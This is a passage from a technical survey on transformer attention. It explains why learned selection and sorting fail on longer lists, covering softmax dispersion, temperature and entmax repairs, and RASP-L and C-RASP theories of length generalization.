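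If the question comes before the list, the model uses another method. It can check each item against the condition immediately and store the result at that item's position. When the question comes after the list, the causal mask means the items' vectors can't depend on it, so the comparison has to wait until the end. Sharma and colleagues tested this by putting the question first and replacing one item's stored vectors with vectors from a run in which that item was the right answer. The model then chose that item, even though it didn't answer the question in the prompt. With the question at the end, the same replacement had little effect.

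### How far the small models are a guide

The evidence from small models carries over to large ones best for single lookups. The program that Huang and colleagues recovered for copying strings without repeated symbols is an induction head, which researchers have also found in large language models. Filter heads use queries and keys much as the small models do. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to amount to a short program, but that parts of one might.

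The details of the sorting experiments are a much weaker guide to large models. A second head was enough to remove the failure of single-stage models, and large models have dozens of heads in each layer. They also have position encodings and were trained on numbers in many contexts besides sorting. The filter-head experiments don't show how large models find the smallest number or sort a list, because they only tested conditions based on meaning in short lists. Two large models, or one model given two versions of a prompt, can probably still reach the same answer in different ways and fail on different inputs.

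Tests of large models on sorting itself mostly look at the output. *SortBench* (2025) scores whether a model returns a valid list, whether the list contains the original items, and whether they are in order. The models it compared did not differ significantly on lists of up to 8 items. On longer lists, they returned more invalid lists, were less faithful to the original items, and mostly got worse at ordering them. These models included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the lengths at which their results worsened are out of date.

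The separate scores are still useful because a list can be in perfect order but missing an item. A model that sorts by successor queries would make this mistake whenever its attention skipped the next item and landed on the one after it. Other faults could produce the same output, so finding the cause in a large model would take the kind of intervention researchers have used on the small ones.

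## Why learned selection fails on longer lists and what repairs it

A head that selects reliably among 16 items can fail among 4,000, even though the task hasn't changed. Part of the reason is dispersion, which follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that every score lies between a and b, however long the list is, and that the inverse temperature β is fixed. Before normalisation, an item's weight is then at most e^(βb), and the n weights add up to at least n·e^(βa). No item can therefore receive more than

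e^(β(b − a)) / n

of the attention. Swapping a and b gives a lower limit of e^(−β(b − a))/n, so every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

For example, with scores −x and β = 1, the 3 in the list 7, 3, 9, 4 gets a weight of 72%, but a single 3 among 999,999 nines gets only 0.04%.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with a finite vocabulary always has such limits on its scores. There are only finitely many input vectors, so they are bounded. Feed-forward layers are continuous, so they can't turn bounded vectors into unbounded ones, and attention only averages vectors. The queries and keys therefore stay bounded after any fixed number of layers, with the same bound for every n.

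How soon this matters depends on the spread, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores. The researchers gave about 4,000 tokens of code to Gemma 2B, an open language model from Google. The spread was 5.7 in the average head and 14.8 in the widest. With a spread of 5.7, no token out of 4,000 can get more than 7% of the weight. With 14.8, one token can get 99.8%, and the limit becomes significant only at millions of tokens. In the larger Gemma 7B, the widest spread was 32.7, which raises that length to about a hundred trillion tokens. So dispersion is certain once the input is long enough, but we can't conclude from the theorem alone that a given model fails at a given length.

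Exact constructions avoid the theorem's limit the same way they avoid the one in Michael Hahn's 2020 result, by letting β or the position embeddings grow with the length of the list. The limit doesn't affect constructions that count with uniform attention, because they never rely on a single large weight. Training, however, does little to make a model's attention sharper than its training lists require. The small models that learned to return the largest of four numbers ended up with attention just sharp enough for lists of four.

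### Finding the maximum of a longer list

Veličković and colleagues tested this on a task they call maximum retrieval. Each item has a priority and one of ten classes, and the network must return the class of the item with the highest priority. The network has a single attention head between two feed-forward networks. They trained it on lists of up to 16 items and tested it on longer ones, averaging the results over ten training runs.

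| Items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

At 16,384 items, the network does little better than guessing. The second row shows a repair that leaves the trained parameters unchanged. It computes the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how spread out they are, and uses it to decide how much to raise β. To set this rule, the researchers collected lists on which the maximum did not get the highest score, worked out which β would have given the maximum the most weight, and fitted a formula to the results. The formula multiplies β by at most about 2.4, which is very little for lists that grow a thousandfold.

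They also fine-tuned Gemma 2B on text versions of thirty textbook algorithms. The model did better on nearly all of them when it used adaptive temperature during training as well, though bubble sort and heapsort were among the exceptions.

Giving the highest-scoring item all the weight works only if that item is the right one, and on long lists it often isn't.

### Errors that sharper attention can't fix

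In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mostafa Mohsenvand separates dispersion from two other failures. One is that learned scores are too coarse. If priorities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, adjacent priorities are about 0.06 apart in a list of 16 but 0.00024 apart in a list of 4,096. Training on short lists never requires a network to distinguish priorities that close.

Mohsenvand trained 20 softmax networks on maximum retrieval and examined the scores they had learned. Within each class, the score rose with priority, but each class also had its own offset, worth 0.0019 to 0.0060 of the priority range depending on the network. With an offset of 0.003, an item with priority 0.996 can beat one with priority 0.998 because it belongs to a favoured class. This almost never matters among 16 items, but among 4,096 there are usually several items that close to the top.

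Giving all the weight to the highest-scoring item eliminates dispersion, but in these networks it raised accuracy at 4,096 items from 17.6% to only 36.3%. After this change, the offsets alone predict each network's accuracy to within half a percentage point, so they account for nearly all the remaining errors.

The other failure affects looped networks, where small errors can build up from one pass to the next. Mohsenvand trained such a network on depth-first search to predict each node's parent, the node from which the search reached it. At the depths in the training data, the right parent's score exceeded the highest score for a wrong parent by about 15. At greater depths this margin fell to between 4.4 and −0.6, and when it is negative the network predicts the wrong parent.

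Shortest paths show the same problem. On a map of 250 towns, the farthest town was 63 roads from the start, while routes in the training maps had at most 15 roads. For each town, the network had to identify the previous town on the shortest route. Three networks that carried real numbers from pass to pass got 58, 27 and 137 towns right. Three networks that carried bits and exact route lengths got all 250 right, though they also had less to learn because a fixed rule added up the route lengths for them. The hand-built computer Loom uses the same remedy by rounding every stored bit after each pass.

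### Scaling the scores with the length

The sharpness condition suggests multiplying the scores by log n. To test this without other sources of error, Mohsenvand used the card game SET, in which certain combinations of three cards form a set. The task is to decide whether any two cards on the table complete a set with the card in hand, so the candidates are pairs. Mohsenvand set the weights by hand so that a correct pair always beats the others by the same margin. A β chosen for 8 cards, or 28 pairs, fails from 48 cards onwards. If β grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs, every answer is right up to 364 cards, the largest table tested.

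Networks trained on 8 cards also improve with sharper attention. At 364 cards they were right 72.0% of the time. Multiplying their attention scores by 2, 4 and 8 raised this to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%.

Logarithmic scaling is enough here because the margin doesn't shrink as n grows, as it does in maximum retrieval. If n scores are evenly spaced over a fixed range, the rule for critical inverse temperatures puts the required β at about 0.69n. For 4,096 items, that β is about 2,800, whereas ln n is 8.3.

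Real heads don't seem to follow a single rule either. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 120 million parameters in which each head could learn its own scaling. The heads learned very different curves, and log n fitted many of them poorly. A power of log n, with a different exponent for each head, fitted better.

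### Giving irrelevant items no weight at all

Softmax disperses because every item gets some weight, however low its score. The alternative α-entmax sets low weights to exactly zero. It gives position j the weight

wⱼ = max(0, (α − 1)βsⱼ − τ)^(1/(α − 1)),

where the threshold τ takes whatever value makes the weights add up to 1. As α approaches 1, this becomes softmax. Vasylenko and colleagues use α = 1.5, so the exponent is 2.

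We return to the scores −x for 7, 3, 9, 4. With β = 1, the 3 gets 83% of the weight, the 4 gets 17%, and the 7 and 9 get nothing. With β = 2, the 3 gets everything. By the formula, the top item gets all the weight whenever β times the margin is at least 1/(α − 1), which is 2 here. This condition doesn't depend on the length of the list, so with β = 2 we could add a million whole numbers larger than 3 and the 3 would still have a weight of exactly 1.

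This removes the effect of items that score far below the top, but not of items that score close to it. In maximum retrieval, the number of priorities within any fixed distance of the highest grows with n, so more items share the weight. But scores in longer lists also tend to be more spread out, so a fixed β can cut off items that the head needs. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore let each head compute a scaling factor from the length and content of the input.

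They compared the methods on small transformers they had trained on 64-token sequences. In associative recall, the model must return the values for given keys. An answer counts only if it is entirely correct.

| Task and test length | Softmax | Softmax, log n scaling | α-entmax | α-entmax, learned scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative recall, 256 times longer | 80.2% | 90.6% | 66.8% | 99.0% |
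| Associative recall, 1,024 times longer | 3.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% | 95.3% |
| Sorting, 2 times longer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Sorting, 4 times longer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Sorting, 8 times longer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On maximum retrieval, α-entmax with learned scaling stayed above 60% accuracy at 4,096 items. On copying, log n scaling did best, reaching 95.8% at 64 times the training length, compared with 86.6% for α-entmax with learned scaling.

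The zeros for softmax on sorting are surprising, because the softmax models that researchers decompiled into short programs sorted lists three times as long as the ones they were trained on. Softmax alone therefore can't explain the failure. The two studies differ in position encodings and training data, among other things, so the table is better evidence of how the methods compare than of each method's limits.

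In larger models, scaling mattered more than sparsity. Vasylenko and colleagues trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, then tested whether they could find a piece of information hidden in texts of about 16,000 tokens. Models with softmax found it 0.8% of the time, and those with plain α-entmax 1.2%. Adding log n scaling to softmax raised this to 75.2%, and adding learned scaling to α-entmax raised it to 97.4%. On a harder version with about 8,000 tokens, even the best method succeeded only 25.4% of the time.

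### Counting rivals

Mohsenvand's repair replaces the weighted average with a count. For each item, the layer counts the other items with a higher priority, then selects the item whose count is zero. For 7, 3, 9, 4, the counts are 1, 3, 0 and 2, so the layer selects 9, the maximum. This is the rank program with the order reversed. Mohsenvand describes it as reading attention at zero temperature, because the limit of softmax as β grows depends only on the best score and the number of positions that share it.

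The layer compares priorities directly, so there are no learned scores whose offsets could change the order. It also passes on only bits, which record the results of comparisons between counts. A yes-or-no test has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use that slope to improve the weights. During training, the network therefore computes its output with the yes-or-no tests but updates its weights using the slope of a smooth curve.

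In all ten training runs, the network trained on lists of 5 to 16 items was right on at least 99.95% of lists at every size up to 16,384. It erred only on lists whose two highest priorities were equal in the computer's number format. When Mohsenvand trained the same network with a soft count, accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items. Replacing the soft count with a hard one after training, without changing the weights, raised it to at least 99.96%. The soft-count network had learned the right comparisons and made errors only when adding them up, whereas the ordinary softmax networks had also learned slightly wrong scores.

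The network succeeds partly because it is given an exact way to compare two numbers, while the softmax and α-entmax networks have to learn scores that put the numbers in order. This makes the evaluation somewhat unfair, though a built-in comparison is reasonable for list algorithms. The built-in comparison also guarantees that the answer depends only on the order of the numbers. Replacing the numbers with others in the same order changed none of the 5.3 million answers tested.

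The general version of the layer takes a lot of memory and computation because it stores a vector for every pair of items and checks each pair against every possible third item. For 1,000 items, each pass needs a million vectors and a billion checks per channel, compared with a million scores for an ordinary head. This lets the layer compute relations that involve combinations of items, such as whether one town can be reached from another through a third. Mohsenvand trained it on thirty textbook algorithms with at most 16 items and tested it with 64. Twelve of the tasks use numbers only by comparing them, and on nine of these it got every test input right in every run.

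### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

These repairs all change how attention works. Other researchers have tried to predict which tasks an ordinary transformer will learn well enough to handle inputs longer than those it trained on. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that this length generalization is likely if a short program in the language RASP-L solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on short inputs.

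RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP that uses only small integers. A program can compare positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't do other arithmetic with them. It can't halve a position, for example, because position embeddings that make this easy for 20 tokens may not work for 50. RASP-L also lets attention take a minimum or maximum. A program can then sort in a single line, since each new item is the smallest one larger than the last.

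The experiments matched the conjecture. Models trained to sort lists whose maximum length was at least 35 items did well on lists of 50. Models trained to count through sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect up to 150. Copying worked when all symbols were different, because an induction head can then find the next one. Copying failed when there were only two different symbols, because the model would have to track positions exactly. Addition and parity also failed, doing no better than chance on inputs just five tokens longer than those in training.

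More convincingly, Zhou and colleagues changed the outcome by changing the format. For parity, they had the model write down the running result after each 1, which turns the task into a series of simple steps with a short RASP-L program. Most of the models trained this way on inputs of slightly more than 35 bits could handle inputs of 50 bits.

Varied data is just as important. When all training examples had the same length, even counting did not generalise. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained small transformers on strings of a's and b's, 31 to 40 letters long, either to copy them or to swap the two letters. The models failed as soon as the strings got longer. Their output was mostly correct but stopped too early, as if ending at a familiar length were part of the task.

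### A version with a proof

"Likely" and "short" are hard to define precisely, and RASP-L lacks a full formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task has no RASP-L program. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, the counting language from the first section. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add and subtract counts, and compare them. Their version can use positions only in a repeating pattern, such as odd and even, or within a fixed distance.

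A successor query over digits is easy to write this way. Suppose the model has just written 4. The rule for writing 7 next is:

```
current item = 4
count of 5s  = 0
count of 6s  = 0
count of 7s  ≥ 1
```

One such rule for each pair of digits sorts any list without repeats. For lists with repeats, the program can compare the number of copies before and after the separator.

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised learner. For each n, it chooses a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length n/2 and is as simple as possible, by a measure that includes depth, precision and the size of the weights. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is correct up to length n once n is large enough. This is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong one fails at some finite length, so long enough training inputs rule them all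 out.

Dispersion does not arise in either theory, because Zhou and colleagues allow infinitely large weights and Huang and colleagues multiply all scores by log n. C-RASP also assumes a fixed alphabet, so it does not cover maximum retrieval with real-valued priorities. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) fills part of this gap with a variant called C*-RASP, which has a similar guarantee when the vocabulary grows along with the training inputs.

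To show that some tasks have no C-RASP program, Huang and colleagues again give Alice the first half of the input and Bob the second. If a task has such a program, Alice can tell Bob everything he needs in a message of order log n bits, because a few counts are enough. Copying an arbitrary string would take a message as long as the string, so it has no C-RASP program, and neither does addition.

The theory also explains why trained transformers keep making occasional mistakes on tasks like deciding whether the last non-blank letter in a string of a's, b's and blanks is a b. A two-state automaton can do this task, but no C-RASP program can. This fits the fact that breaking ties by position to pick the latest of many matches requires β to grow in proportion to n, so a factor of log n is too small.

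C-RASP predicted the results well in experiments on 17 formal languages, with training inputs of up to 50 symbols and test inputs of up to 150. The models handled longer strings in all 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that the tasks in this line of work all lie in TC0, so circuit classes can't predict which of them will generalise.

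### How long the training inputs have to be

The guarantee holds "from some n onwards", but Huang and colleagues give no way to calculate that n. Yang and colleagues later proved that no algorithm can calculate it for C-RASP in general, even with two layers. For any equation in whole numbers, there is a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its symbols solve the equation. This program differs from one that rejects every string only on strings that encode a solution. If we could calculate a sufficient training length, we could test all strings up to that length and find out whether the equation has a solution. Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this for all equations.

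Bounds do exist for more limited models. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) derives them by showing that, given two transformers, every long input has a short one on which both behave almost as they do on the long input. If the transformers agree on all short inputs, they must therefore nearly agree on long ones. For two-layer transformers, the length up to which they must agree grows with the size of the weights.

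Real training uses only a sample of the possible inputs, so the number of examples matters as well as their length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) study both in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, for fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. Such transformers correspond to partially ordered automata, so an automaton of this kind can track whether the trained transformer and the correct one have disagreed. If that automaton's longest chain of states has C steps, strings shorter than C may never reveal a difference between the two transformers.

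On a random string over an alphabet of s symbols, each new symbol moves the automaton forward with a probability of at least 1/s until it reaches a final state. The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the chance of at least C forward moves. Take two symbols and C = 10:

| Length of training strings | Chance of at least 10 forward moves | Examples needed, relative to length 30 |
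|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,002 |
| 20 | 59% | 1.7 |
| 30 | 98% | 1 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the required number of examples by a factor of about 600. Increasing it to 30 helps much less, and beyond that it is better to add examples rather than length. The experiments also showed that a few long strings can help more than many short ones with the same total number of tokens. The exact bounds are less useful in practice, because in the worst case C grows at least in proportion to the number of values a coordinate can take, up to 65,536 for 16-bit numbers.

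### When a program exists but training still fails

A variant of parity looks like a counterexample to the C-RASP theory. In this variant, a string is correct only if it has an even number of a's, at most 50. A C-RASP program can list the allowed counts (0, 2, 4, ..., 50), so the theory predicts length generalization, but trained transformers fail to generalize this way.

In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain this by program length. They study two fragments of C-RASP, one with a single layer of counting and one that matches fixed-precision transformers. In both, the number of examples that suffices grows exponentially with program length, whereas earlier results allowed for doubly exponential growth. To prove this, they write strings in compressed form, so that a million a's in a row take only about 20 bits. Any two different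 programs then disagree on some string whose compressed form is short, and there are only exponentially many short forms to check.

For bounded parity with a limit of 2k, the program has to list k + 1 counts, so the bound on the number of examples is exponential in k. To check whether a string has more than k a's, the program only has to contain the number k, which takes about log k digits. The bound is then a power of k, and in experiments the models learned this task almost perfectly. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because these upper bounds show how many examples are enough and don't prove that bounded parity needs exponentially many.

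Even for a task with a short program, the result can depend on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and often the order of the training data. Zhou and colleagues trained 20 models for each setting in their addition and parity experiments, and where the method worked, it worked for most but not all of them. Three of the six SET networks in Mohsenvand's study had fallen to chance at 364 cards. The two groups of sorting models described in the previous section differed only in their initial weights.

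Huang and colleagues' idealised learner can't account for this, since every sequence of transformers it can choose eventually generalises. Henry and colleagues come closer with one of their learners, which draws random weights until it finds some that fit all the training examples. Their guarantee allows for a small probability of an unlucky draw. But gradient descent doesn't choose weights this way, so we can't infer much from that probability about how often a real training run will fail.
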